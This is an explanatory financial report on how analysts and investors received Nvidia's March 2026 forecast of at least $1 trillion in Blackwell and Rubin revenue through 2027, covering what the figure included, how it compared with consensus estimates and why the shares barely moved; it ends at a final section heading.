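# How investors and analysts received Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast of March 2026

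## What did Huang forecast, and what did the $1 trillion count?

Nvidia, an American company, designs chips for training and running AI models. On 16 March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast that its Blackwell and Rubin chip families would bring in at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027. Most stock analysts praised the figure, but the shares rose less than 2% that day and fell the next.

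Huang made the forecast at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, which is held in San Jose each March. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, Huang said that the largest share of attendees came from financial services, and that he hoped they were developers and not traders.

Blackwell was the generation of AI chips on sale at the time. Rubin is its successor, and Nvidia calls it Vera Rubin when paired with the company's Vera processor. Customers mostly buy these chips in complete racks that include processors and networking. On NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in February, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had just shipped the first Vera Rubin samples and would begin production shipments in the second half of the year. So on the day of the forecast, any sales Nvidia had already made toward the $1 trillion were of Blackwell, and practically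 all of the Rubin revenue was still to come.

### The fiscal calendar and some investing terms

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 is therefore roughly calendar 2025, fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026, and fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. Huang's forecast uses calendar years, while analysts mostly estimate in fiscal years, so comparing the two requires shifting by one year.

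Even Nvidia's own executives mix up calendar and fiscal years. In November 2025, Kress was asked about the company's earlier forecast. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, she said that several quarters remained until the end of "calendar year '26", and then that Nvidia would see further orders "shippable by fiscal year '26". Fiscal 2026 had only about two months left, so she presumably meant calendar 2026 both times.

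Analysts writing about the forecast often refer to the consensus and to price targets. The consensus is the average of analysts' published estimates, and it varies with the data provider and the date. A price target is the share price an analyst expects, usually within 12 months. *Nvidia GTC in DC Blackwell expectations increase* (Otto, 2025) gives examples of both from 30 October 2025, using data from Visible Alpha. Analysts on average expected data center revenue (Nvidia's sales of chips, networking and systems for data centers) of $264.9 billion in fiscal 2027. They expected earnings of $6.65 a share, and their average price target was $228, 13% above the share price.

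The third term, the forward price-to-earnings ratio, can be calculated from the same numbers. The $228 target was 13% above the share price, so the price was about $202. Dividing that by the $6.65 of expected earnings gives a ratio of about 30, so a buyer paid about $30 for each dollar of profit that analysts expected over the coming year. The ratio falls when the price falls, but a share can also become cheaper by this measure if analysts raise their earnings estimates and the price stays the same.

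### The $500 billion forecast of October 2025

The $1 trillion forecast updated an earlier figure. In late October 2025, at an additional GTC in Washington, Huang said that Blackwell and Rubin would bring in $500 billion. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, reports that Huang originally spoke of $500 billion over the next five quarters, and of outselling the previous generation of chips, Hopper, five times over.

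Nvidia's finance team then corrected the chief executive. It said the $500 billion was the total for shipments over 2025 and 2026, and that Nvidia had already shipped 30% of it. The total also included networking products.

The correction meant that considerably less was still to come than listeners had thought. Thirty percent of $500 billion is $150 billion, which leaves $350 billion for future quarters. (Zuhair instead gives $100 billion shipped and $307 billion ahead, but those figures total only $407 billion and don't fit the 30%.) On Nvidia's November earnings call, Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore put the $150 billion and $350 billion figures to the company, which confirmed them.

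The forecast contributed to a rally in Nvidia's shares that had already begun. That same month Nvidia became the first company to reach a market value of $5 trillion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026).

On the November call, Kress said Nvidia had "visibility" of half a trillion dollars in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Fortune (2025) quoted those dates but still presented the figure as a forecast for the next 14 months, a misunderstanding that the finance team had tried to clear up weeks before. In December, according to Deep News' *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal* (2025), Kress added that the total left out the next agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which the two companies were still negotiating. The omission was significant because, in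 a September letter of intent, the two had planned at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would use as much power as more than 8 million American homes.

On 25 February 2026, three weeks before Huang replaced October's $500 billion figure, Kress said that Nvidia expected revenue to grow in every quarter of calendar 2026 and to exceed the amount included in that figure.

### What Huang said on 16 and 17 March

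Huang gave the new forecast about 52 minutes into the keynote. He recalled seeing $500 billion of "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" through 2026, and joked that nobody in the hall looked impressed. He then said, "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion." He added that Nvidia would run short of supply: "I am certain computing demand will be much higher than that."

The dates in this passage are muddled. Huang dated the $500 billion forecast to the same time last year, then a moment later said the Washington event was only a few months ago. NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a slide deck the company released after the conference, also puts the two forecasts a year apart. But the $500 billion forecast dates from late October, less than five months before the $1 trillion one. Readers who rely on the deck will think the sales Nvidia expected doubled over a year, when the increase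 was much faster and, as explained below, much smaller than a doubling.

At a press conference the next day, Huang said the figure was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion" by the end of 2027, Nellis and Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters in *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*. In a television interview that day, he pointed out that 21 months remained until the end of 2027 (CNBC, *Transcript*, 2026). Customers could keep placing orders during that time, so the $1 trillion counted only what Nvidia could already see.

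Huang also said in the interview that he published the number to give everybody "a baseline". Suppliers have to build factories and reserve capacity long before Nvidia sells the finished racks, so they need to know roughly how large the company expects to be. A figure meant to get suppliers to invest has a somewhat different purpose from one meant to guide shareholders. Suppliers mainly need to know that demand will not fall short, while shareholders want to know how far it will exceed what the share price already assumes, which "at least" does not do much to tell them.

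The third occasion was a meeting with financial analysts, where Huang warned that the figure did not have "94 digits of accuracy", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) CEO says forecast only captures Blackwell and Rubin* adds that Huang expected to close, book and ship more than $1 trillion of business, and that the forecast left out new products, regions and markets.

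### Revenue, orders, demand or opportunity

Journalists and analysts described the $1 trillion differently. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) called it revenue. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026) said the chips would help generate $1 trillion in sales, a looser description because that total could include sales of other products. Reuters called it a "revenue opportunity", Constellation Research called it orders, and Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics chip market, called it a pipeline of purchase orders.

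Nvidia also described the figure inconsistently. In its live blog of the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) paraphrased Huang as seeing at least $1 trillion "in revenue from 2025 through 2027", but the slide deck uses the terms "demand" and "visibility".

These terms imply different levels of commitment. A company records revenue when it delivers the goods, so a revenue forecast can later be checked against Nvidia's published accounts. An order is a customer's request for goods that Nvidia has yet to deliver. How firm it is depends on the contract, and customers can sometimes delay or cancel. Demand is vaguer, because it can include purchases that a customer has only said it is planning. "Opportunity" commits Nvidia to almost nothing, since it can include sales the company never makes.

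Huang's fullest description, to the analysts on 17 March, ran several of these together. Nvidia had "high confidence, strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders of $1 trillion plus". So the total contains purchase orders, which customers have placed, and forecasts of demand, which bind nobody, and Huang did not say how much of it belonged to each. This is what Nvidia means by visibility. It is a stronger thing than hope and a weaker thing than a signed contract. The December report on OpenAI suggests that the company was fairly strict about what it let in, at least for the $500 billion, since it kept out a very large deal that the two sides had announced but not signed. (The same report calls the $500 billion "bookings", a word that usually refers to firm orders and so probably says too much.)

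Two months later, in NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, Kress expressed "full confidence" in the $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin "revenue we foresee from 2025 through calendar 2027". "Revenue" is the most demanding term for what the figure counts. This is the best wording to hold the company to, because it comes from the chief financial officer's prepared remarks to investors and specifies the product families, the period and the measure.

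Even so, the forecast isn't a guarantee. Both earnings calls opened with the usual legal warning that forward-looking statements carry significant risks, that actual results may differ materially, and that Nvidia takes on no duty to update its statements. Outsiders can also check the $1 trillion against Nvidia's accounts only approximately, because the company divides its data center revenue into computing and networking, and since May also by type of customer, but not by chip family.

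### What belongs to the total

Huang insisted that the forecast covered only Blackwell and Rubin. He told the analysts that he wanted the new figure to be comparable with the October one, which he had built on. In October, Nvidia did not yet have several of the products it was now selling.

"Rubin" can mean either a GPU or the wider platform named after it. In a press release on the day of the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) listed five kinds of rack under the Vera Rubin platform. One is built around Rubin GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the computation in AI. The others are for Vera processors, storage, Ethernet networking and chips based on technology from Groq, a startup whose designs Nvidia licensed in December 2025. On 17 March Huang excluded several of these from the forecast, so it is narrower than the Rubin product line.

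| Product | In the $1 trillion? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin systems | Yes | Huang, on both days |
| Hopper, the generation before Blackwell | No | Huang limited the total to Blackwell and Rubin |
| Groq-based chips | No | Huang to analysts, in Constellation Research; also Nellis and Cherney |
| CPUs sold on their own | No | Huang to analysts, in Constellation Research; also Nellis and Cherney |
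| Storage | No | Huang to CNBC, on storage processors |
| Rubin Ultra, a later variant of Rubin | No | Huang to analysts, in Constellation Research; also Nellis and Cherney |
| Networking | Unclear | Nellis and Cherney say no; Zuhair says the October total included it |

Some of these exclusions make no difference to the total. Huang also told the analysts that it left out Feynman, the generation after Rubin, but Reuters reports that Feynman will not arrive until 2028, after the forecast period ends. Rubin Ultra is due before Feynman, so it could well bring in revenue by the end of 2027. Excluding Hopper matters mainly for the first year, when Nvidia was still selling it, and perhaps for China. Washington had approved the H200, a Hopper chip, for some Chinese customers, and any revenue from those sales would be on top of the $1 trillion, though there had been none as of May.

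Huang excluded standalone sales of Nvidia's Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software, from the total. On the May call, he and Kress put those sales at nearly $20 billion for the year. Nvidia also puts one Vera CPU beside every two Rubin GPUs, and nothing Huang said suggests that the total excludes those.

Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026) reports that Groq-based chips, CPUs and storage, which the $1 trillion excluded, could increase Nvidia's opportunity by 25% to 50%. Applied to the whole $1 trillion, that would add $250 billion to $500 billion, but the percentages probably shouldn't be used this way, because "opportunity" is a weak claim about future sales and most of these products had barely gone on sale. Huang himself became more cautious about the Groq-based chips. In March he told CNBC that customers could add them to about 25%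 of their workload. In May he said that the share was then much lower than 20% and that the chips would remain a niche product for some time.

Networking, meaning the switches, cables and adapters that let thousands of GPUs work as one machine, is a harder case. It brought in far more revenue than anything else on the list, with more than $31 billion in fiscal 2026 and $15 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in May.

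Sources conflict on whether the $1 trillion includes networking. Nellis and Cherney, reporting on the press conference, say it leaves out Nvidia's range of networking chips. In the CNBC interview, Huang likewise named CPUs, storage processors and networking as things Nvidia sells "in addition" to what he had counted. But according to Zuhair, the October clarification said the $500 billion did include networking, specifically NVLink, which connects the GPUs within a rack, and InfiniBand, which connects racks to one another. If Huang kept the new figure on the same basis as the old one, as he told the analysts, the $1 trillion should include them too. The list of exclusions that Constellation Research quotes from the analyst session includes Feynman, Rubin Ultra, standalone Vera and Groq, but not networking.

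Treating networking as Huang treated CPUs does not fully reconcile the two accounts. The total would then include the NVLink switches inside a Blackwell rack, because the customer buys them as part of the rack and the rack cannot work without them. It would exclude equipment sold separately, but Zuhair includes InfiniBand, which runs between racks. Kress did not resolve this in May, when she gave separate figures for computing and networking and then repeated the $1 trillion without tying it to either.

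The evidence somewhat favors the view that the $1 trillion Huang forecast in March excludes at least the networking equipment Nvidia sells separately. Huang's own words support this, as do reports by two journalists who covered his press conference. The evidence that the figure includes this equipment is a secondhand account of what the company had said about an earlier number. Nobody at Nvidia has confirmed exactly what the $1 trillion includes.

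If networking revenue stayed flat at the $15 billion a quarter reported in May, it would total $120 billion over the eight quarters of fiscal 2027 and 2028. Adding the $31 billion from fiscal 2026 would bring the three-year total to about $150 billion, equal to 15% of the $1 trillion forecast. Any growth would raise that figure, and networking revenue had nearly tripled in the year to May. An analyst who compares the $1 trillion with an estimate of all data center revenue, including networking, may therefore make Nvidia's forecast look less ambitious than it was.

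Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games under the Blackwell name, and in February Kress credited Blackwell for the growth in gaming revenue. The $1 trillion presumably excludes these cards, since Axios and Reuters both took it to be about AI chips. Including them would not change the total much, because gaming revenue was $3.7 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

### Three years of sales in one number

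Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast runs from 2025, the starting year given in the company's live blog, through 2027. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of chip sales in 2027 alone, or of a yearly rate, because companies report revenue by the quarter and by the year. The reporting made this mistake easier. Huang said "through 2027" in the keynote without giving a starting year, Axios did the same, and the headline on Nellis and Cherney's report has "by 2027".

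Reading the $1 trillion as a yearly figure is a big mistake. Nvidia's data center revenue in fiscal 2026 was $194 billion, so $1 trillion a year would have been about five times as much. Spread evenly over three years, the forecast comes to about $333 billion a year.

The total can't realistically be spread evenly over the three years either, because the first was already over. If fiscal 2026 stands in for calendar 2025, at most its $194 billion in data center revenue could count toward the total, since that figure includes some Hopper sales and all of networking. The forecast therefore implied sales of at least $806 billion over the next two years, or about $403 billion a year, a little over twice the data center revenue of fiscal 2026. That is very fast growth for a company of Nvidia's size, but far less than a fivefold increase.

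October's figure of $500 billion covered two years, while the $1 trillion covers three, so the average per year rose by one third, from $250 billion to $333 billion. Jon Peddie Research described the change as a doubling, but that compares totals for periods of different lengths.

Huang's forecast didn't include a separate figure for 2027. Subtracting $500 billion from $1 trillion gives the amount needed that year only if sales through 2026 come to exactly $500 billion, and Kress had said in February that they would come to more. If they reached $550 billion, for example, Nvidia would need $450 billion in 2027 to reach $1 trillion. Huang did say "at least", so he may have had a higher figure for 2027 in mind. Analysts who wanted a number for that year had to work it out themselves, and the answer depended on what they already expected for 2026.

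## How far did the forecast exceed what analysts already expected?

Huang's forecast of at least $1 trillion in data center revenue from 2025 through 2027 was about 4% higher than the roughly $965 billion analysts expected on average before the keynote. The gap grows if one adds the products Huang left out of his forecast. For 2027 alone, it can shrink to almost nothing, depending on how much Nvidia sells in 2026.

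### What analysts expected before 16 March

The data services FactSet, Visible Alpha and Capital IQ collect forecasts from banks and research firms and publish the averages. The FactSet figure below is from MarketWatch, as cited in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion," why is NVIDIA still struggling* (2026), and the Capital IQ figure is from National Technology News' *Nvidia CEO Huang predicts $1tn in AI chip revenue at product showcase*.

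| Provider | Period | Line of revenue | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet | 2027 | Data center | about $443 billion |
| Visible Alpha | 2025 through 2027 | Data center | about $965 billion |
| Capital IQ | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 together | Total | about $835 billion |

No row in the table matches what Huang counted, which was Blackwell and Rubin alone over three calendar years. The Capital IQ figure is the easiest to misuse because it covers only two years, while Huang's total began in 2025. National Technology News compared the figure directly with the $1 trillion, which is 20% larger, and called Huang's prediction "significantly higher". A comparison that includes the missing year has to add Nvidia's $215.9 billion of fiscal 2026 revenue to the analysts' figure, which brings it to $1.05 trillion, more than Huang forecast.

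That comparison isn't fair to Huang either, because total revenue includes gaming cards and other products outside the data center. Data center revenue was 90% of the total in fiscal 2026. The FactSet and Visible Alpha figures are therefore better comparisons, although they too include some products that Huang excluded.

The three figures agree quite well. Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Prediction*, gives average estimates of total revenue of $369 billion for fiscal 2027 and $480 billion for fiscal 2028. FactSet's $443 billion is 92% of the fiscal 2028 estimate, a believable share for the data center, so it must refer to calendar 2027 or the nearly identical fiscal 2028. Visible Alpha's $965 billion, minus that $443 billion and the $194 billion Nvidia earned in fiscal 2026, leaves $328 billion for fiscal 2027. Capital IQ's figure gives almost the same result. Its $835 billion minus $480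 billion is $355 billion, and 92% of that is $327 billion.

Just before the keynote, analysts probably expected around $328 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2027. This figure is an inference from several providers' averages. It falls between Visible Alpha's averages for that year, which were $306.5 billion in January, according to S&P Global (2026), and $343.4 billion in mid-May, according to Otto (2026).

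Analysts' estimates for Blackwell and Rubin themselves would be a better comparison for Huang's forecast, but they are close to useless. In May, Otto found forecasts of Blackwell revenue for a single quarter ranging from $9 billion to $67 billion. The full-year averages, $137 billion for Blackwell and $38.2 billion for Rubin, add up to only about half of the data center revenue that analysts expected. Otto's explanation is that 31 analysts estimate data center revenue but only 15 give a figure for Blackwell, so some may be leaving it inside the larger total.

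### How analysts got there before Huang did

Analysts had been raising their estimates for months. Visible Alpha's average estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 data center revenue was $247.3 billion in August 2025. It was $264.9 billion on 30 October, two days after Huang's $500 billion forecast in Washington, and rose by another $42 billion by January.

Much of that increase came from analysts catching up with the October forecast. Morningstar calculated in *Nvidia*, a stock note on the Washington event, that $500 billion over two years implied about $300 billion of data center revenue in calendar 2026. That was 13% above Visible Alpha's average estimate at the time. By January the average had passed $300 billion.

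Nvidia then gave analysts reasons to expect more. On 6 January Kress, the finance chief, told a JPMorgan event that strong demand had made the company more optimistic (Longport, *Jensen Huang boldly claims*, 2026). In February Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter ending in April, above analysts' average estimate of $72.9 billion on FactSet. Morningstar reported that management also suggested the $300 billion for 2026 would prove conservative. On the February call, Kress said that Nvidia had inventory and supply commitments in place for future demand, "including shipments extending into calendar 2027" (VectorShift transcript).

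So three weeks before the keynote, analysts knew that the old total was too low and that Nvidia was preparing to ship into the following year, but they had no number from the company for 2027.

### What was left for 2027

Subtracting the old forecast from the new one leaves $500 billion for 2027, which is $57 billion, or 13%, above FactSet's $443 billion. The October forecast happened to beat the analysts' average for 2026 by the same margin.

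But the more Nvidia sells in 2026, the less it needs to sell in 2027 to reach $1 trillion, and Kress had already said that sales would exceed the old forecast of $500 billion. The table below uses three totals for 2025 and 2026 combined: the old forecast, the sum of analysts' estimates (roughly $522 billion), and a more optimistic $550 billion. It treats fiscal years as calendar years and counts all of fiscal 2026's $194 billion in data center revenue toward Huang's total.

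| 2025 and 2026 together | 2026 alone | Left for 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Compared with $443 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $306 billion | $500 billion | 63% | 13% higher |
| $522 billion | $328 billion | $478 billion | 46% | 8% higher |
| $550 billion | $356 billion | $450 billion | 26% | 2% higher |

The last row is plausible. Analysts expected about $73 billion of data center revenue in the quarter ending in April. If that rose by about $11 billion in each of the next three quarters, the year's total would be about $356 billion. Nvidia's guidance implied total revenue would rise by almost $10 billion in the April quarter, from $68.1 billion to $78 billion, so Nvidia would have to grow only slightly faster than that.

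In that case the surprise for 2027 is $7 billion, less than the noise in the estimates. Kindig's two averages for total revenue in fiscal 2028 differ by more than $10 billion. Adding up the quarterly estimates gives $490.5 billion, while the annual estimates give $480 billion.

Even then, the forecast contained some good news. If analysts expected $522 billion through 2026 and Nvidia sells $550 billion, it beats their estimates by $28 billion. Adding the $7 billion for 2027 gives $35 billion, the same as the difference between $1 trillion and $965 billion. A stronger 2026 makes the surprise come earlier but doesn't make it smaller. The three-year comparison is therefore more reliable, because it doesn't depend on guessing how Huang would have divided the total between years.

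Even that comparison depends on whether the analysts' three years are calendar or fiscal years. Fiscal years would run from late January 2025 to late January 2028, so they would include January 2028, which Huang's period leaves out, and omit January 2025, which it includes. This matters because Nvidia was growing so fast. Based on the quarterly estimates Kindig lists, analysts expected about $40 billion of data center revenue in January 2028 alone, while Nvidia was earning something over $10 billion a month three years earlier. Replacing January 2028 with January 2025 would take nearly $30 billion off the analysts' total and almost double the gap, to about $65 billion or 7%. But Nvidia closes its books in late January, so it may well be treating fiscal years as calendar years too, in which case the gap would not need this adjustment.

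### Adding back what Huang excluded

Because analysts' data center estimates include the products Huang left out, a fair comparison adds those products to Huang's side.

Some of them are small. Kindig puts Blackwell revenue in 2025 at $184 billion including networking, about $10 billion less than all data center revenue in fiscal 2026, and the difference is presumably mostly Hopper. CPUs sold on their own are worth more. Nvidia later estimated them at nearly $20 billion for one year. Analysts didn't have that figure in March, but when Huang was asked at the analyst meeting on 17 March how much the other products would add, he put CPUs at about 5%, according to Wallstreetcn's *In addition to the important GTC conference speech* (2026).

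Huang also told the meeting that the $1 trillion would become $1.25 trillion if all of those orders included Groq-based chips. Nobody should expect Nvidia to reach that figure, because customers had already received well over $150 billion of the systems in the total, and Nvidia planned to ship the first Groq-based racks only in the second half of 2026. If customers bought $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin systems in 2027 and spent a tenth of that 25% increase on Groq-based equipment, it would add $12.5 billion.

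Rubin Ultra's contribution is harder to estimate. Morningstar expects revenue from it to arrive in the second half of 2027, which would leave at most two quarters of sales in the forecast period. Some customers would presumably buy it instead of ordinary Rubin, so not all of that revenue would be additional.

Networking is the most important item and the one the sources disagree on. At the rate Nvidia reported in May, networking would bring in about $150 billion over the three years.

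| Counted on Nvidia's side | Three-year total | Compared with $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin as forecast | $1,000 billion | 4% higher |
| Plus Hopper and one year of standalone CPUs | $1,030 billion | 7% higher |
| Plus all networking | $1,180 billion | 22% higher |

The October numbers suggest that the last row is wrong. If it were right, the analysts who were unimpressed by the forecast would have made a serious mistake. Without networking, Nvidia's data center revenue in fiscal 2026 (roughly calendar 2025) was at most $163 billion. Adding Morningstar's $300 billion for 2026 gives at most $463 billion, well short of $500 billion. With networking, the 2025 figure rises to $194 billion and the total to $494 billion. Kindig's figures, $184 billion and $320 billion, also include networking and add up to $504 billion.

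So the October forecast almost certainly included most networking sales, and Huang said the March forecast was comparable. If the networking chips that Nellis and Cherney reported as excluded are only those sold separately from the racks, the true gap is between 7% and 22%, and probably nearer 7%, because the October total seems to have been large enough to include nearly all of Nvidia's networking sales.

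### Why analysts disagreed about the same number

Several analysts and journalists found the forecast unremarkable. Bloomberg wrote that it did not represent a major acceleration in sales growth, because it doubled the old outlook's total but also covered an additional year. The figures for 2027 support this. Data center revenue grew 68% in fiscal 2026, and in the earlier table it grows 63% in 2027 in the most generous row and considerably more slowly in the other two. Constellation Research went further and said Wall Street read the projection as weaker growth than expected.

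Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research thought the outlook was impressive in absolute terms but saw little upside compared with the consensus, according to Wallstreetcn. The same article cites a note by Ruben Roy of the investment bank Stifel, who thought the update did more to confirm existing expectations than to raise them. Roy still recommended buying the shares.

Beth Kindig, who runs the research firm I/O Fund, made the argument at greatest length. Kindig calculated that the forecast implied about $500 billion in 2027, or $125 billion a quarter, when analysts already expected $114 billion, $119 billion, $125.5 billion and $132 billion for the four quarters. Those estimates total $490.5 billion, within 2% of the implied figure.

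This makes the match look closer than it was, because the quarterly estimates are for Nvidia's total revenue, including gaming, while the $500 billion is for Blackwell and Rubin. FactSet's data center figure is a fairer comparison, and the same subtraction gives a gap of 13%. Kindig also published on 27 March, 11 days after the keynote, when some analysts may already have raised their estimates in response. She has an interest in the subject, since she and the I/O Fund own Nvidia shares and the article presents the forecast as confirming a prediction she made in 2024. That interest doesn't obviously favor saying that analysts already expected the forecast, though, because a shareholder would normally gain from making it sound impressive.

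By contrast, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan calculated that the forecast implied $50 billion to $70 billion more data center revenue in 2026 and 2027 than analysts expected. Wells Fargo's analysts wrote that the updated order visibility "beats the bogey", as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. "Bogey" is traders' slang for the number a company has to beat to please investors. Morningstar concluded that fiscal 2028 data center revenue would be well above $500 billion, higher than FactSet's average, and that the products Huang excluded might also bring in meaningful revenue.

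Sur and Goldberg disagree less than it seems. Analysts expected about $771 billion of data center revenue over 2026 and 2027 ($328 billion plus $443 billion). If Sur's range covers the two years together, as it appears to, it is between 6% and 9% of that total. The range also fits the sums above, which put the basic gap at $35 billion, or about $65 billion with Hopper and standalone CPUs included. Sur could call this upside and Goldberg could call it not very much, and both would be describing the same few percent. A surprise of $60 billion would be enormous for most companies, but it was less than the revenue Nvidia had just reported for a single quarter.

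Huang's figure was also a minimum based on what Nvidia could see in March 2026, while an analyst's estimate is a guess at eventual sales that can turn out too high or too low. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein made this point in a note on 17 March, according to Wallstreetcn. He wrote that the figure was a snapshot, that seven quarters remained, and that revenue from other data center products would come on top. A minimum that exceeds the average analyst estimate is better news than a central forecast of the same size. The $500 billion forecast from October is a good precedent, because within four months Kress was telling investors that Nvidia would beat it.

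The counterargument is that investors knew about that precedent too. Kindig shows how far analysts have had to raise their published estimates. In early 2024 the average estimate of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028 was $138.3 billion. By March 2025 it was $294 billion, and a year later it was $480 billion. An investor who had watched this happen would probably have expected more than the published average. A forecast 4% above the consensus could easily disappoint such an investor, which would explain what Constellation Research observed. Wells Fargo evidently believed that the forecast exceeded these informal expectations too. Nobody publishes them, so outsiders can't check who was right.

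C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald was much further from the consensus than anyone else. Muse thought the forecast might be slightly misunderstood and could mean earnings of around $15 a share in calendar 2027, 40% above the average analyst estimate of $10.69. A revenue surprise of a few percent could not explain a gap that large. At unchanged profit margins and share count, $15 would take roughly $670 billion of revenue in 2027, much more than Nvidia committed to by forecasting "at least $1 trillion". Muse may have assumed that the $1 trillion covers only 2026 and 2027, as investingLive (2026) did in a market note during the keynote. The note estimated total revenue of $300 billion to $320 billion for fiscal 2027, which would leave about $690 billion for the following year. That estimate was low, since four quarters at Nvidia's existing guidance of $78 billion would total $312 billion without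 any growth. Muse may instead have assumed that Nvidia would sell far more than the $1 trillion minimum, plus large amounts of networking and Groq-based equipment.

### Was the forecast already in the share price?

Kindig concluded that if analysts had already built $1 trillion into their models, the forecast was "priced in", meaning that investors had already paid for it and Huang's announcement gave them no reason to pay more.

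The argument has two steps, and the first is mostly sound. Analysts' estimates were within a few percent of the forecast, or perhaps 7% if some of the excluded products are added. The second step, from those estimates to the share price, is weaker. Between 30 October and the keynote, the average estimate of data center revenue for fiscal 2027 rose by about 24%, going by the $328 billion inferred above, while the shares fell about 11%, from roughly $202 to $180. If investors had kept paying the same price for each dollar of expected data center revenue, the shares would have been at about $250. Changes in analysts' revenue estimates therefore don't explain the fall in the share price.

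Morningstar said it was surprised by the "flattish" reaction and thought it suggested that investors were skeptical of the forecast, which is nearly the opposite of Kindig's view. The shares would have no particular reason to rise if their price already reflected the $1 trillion and Nvidia delivered exactly that. But if investors doubted the forecast, the shares should rise as Nvidia's quarterly revenue proves them wrong. At the closing price on the day of the keynote, the shares traded at about 17 times the earnings analysts expected for calendar 2027. That is a low multiple for a company growing so fast, and it fits Morningstar's view better than Kindig's.

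But investors could also have believed the whole forecast and still refused to pay more for the shares. A share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts, and Huang's forecast stopped at the end of 2027. Analysts already expected growth to slow soon after that. On the *All-In* podcast that week, the technology investor Brad Gerstner told Huang that analysts expected Nvidia to grow 30% next year, 20% the year after and 7% by 2029, according to the second Wallstreetcn article. The 30% agrees with the annual estimates Kindig gives for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Huang replied that the analysts did not understand the scale and breadth of AI, but he gave no figure for any year after 2027.

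## Why did the shares barely move?

Nvidia's shares closed 1.65% higher on the day of the $1 trillion forecast and lost almost half of that gain the next day. They moved so little partly because analysts already expected most of the $1 trillion. The other reasons have more to do with the stock market in March 2026, and with how little investors were willing to pay for Nvidia's profits, than with anything Huang said.

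### The share price in the second half of March

The shares closed at $180.25 on Friday 13 March, the last trading day before the conference. On Monday they opened at $182.97, reached a high of $188.88 and closed at $183.22, according to the price tracker Stock Alarm (2026). The high was 4.8% above Friday's close, and White of the Schwab Network said the shares reached it during the keynote. By 3:05 p.m. in New York they were back at $183.86, as Briefing.com reported in *NVIDIA sports solid gain as GTC conference kicks off* (2026).

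Reuters reported a gain of only 1.2% at the close, which would mean a price of about $182.40. The 1.2% figure is probably an error or an early reading, because Bloomberg reported 1.6% and Motley Fool Australia's *Nvidia CEO reveals massive US$1 trillion AI chip opportunity* gives 1.65%, which matches the price record.

InvestingLive guessed that the brief jump came from trading programs that misread the $1 trillion as annual revenue. That's possible, since such programs react to headlines within seconds, but nobody has shown that it happened. A person who believed Nvidia would sell $1 trillion of chips a year would have paid much more than an extra 4.8% for the shares.

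These small percentage changes still amounted to a lot of money. Nvidia had about 24.3 billion shares, so the day's gain of $2.97 a share added about $72 billion to its market value, which ended the day at about $4.45 trillion. The drop from the day's high to the close erased nearly $140 billion of market value.

Almost all of the day's gain came before Huang spoke. The shares opened 1.5% up, hours before the keynote, and added only 25 cents between the opening and the close. In morning trading Nvidia was up about 3%, according to Tiger Newspress' *Chip Stocks Rally as Nvidia's Big GTC Event Is on Deck* (2026), so the shares finished the day lower than before the keynote. Traders call this "buy the rumor, sell the news", a saying Kindig brought up when writing about the forecast. But some other chip stocks also fell back during the day. Intel was up 7% in the morning and closed flat, J2T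 (2026) reported, although AMD kept most of its gain.

The wider market also rose on Monday. The table compares Nvidia with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The index figures come from two reports by the news agency AP, *US stocks climb to their best day since the Iran war began* (2026) and *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/17/2026* (2026), and from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/31/2026* (2026).

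| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | +1.65% | +1.0% |
| 17 March | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Both days together | +0.9% | +1.3% |
| Close on 16 March to close on 30 March | −9.9% | −5.3% |
| 31 March | +5.6% | +2.9% |

On the day of the forecast, Nvidia beat the index by little more than half a percentage point, but by Tuesday evening it was behind. Over the two days, the Nasdaq composite, which includes more technology companies, gained 1.7%, almost twice as much as Nvidia.

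The shares first closed below $176 on Friday 20 March and fell to $165.17 on 30 March. Kindig had called $176 a minor "support", a price at which buyers had tended to step in.

The last two rows of the table suggest that this fall reflected the wider market's decline rather than a delayed reaction by investors to the forecast. On 31 March stocks jumped because investors hoped that the war with Iran might end. That had no particular connection to Nvidia, yet its shares rose almost twice as much as the index. If they usually move that much more than the index, its 5.3% fall accounts for practically all of Nvidia's 9.9% fall.

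By the same measure, the reaction on 16 March looks even weaker. The S&P 500 rose 1.0%, so Nvidia should have gained about 1.9% without any forecast, slightly more than it did. This is only a rough check, because it estimates Nvidia's sensitivity to the market from a single day, and on 17 March the shares and the index moved in opposite directions.

### How much can one day's move tell?

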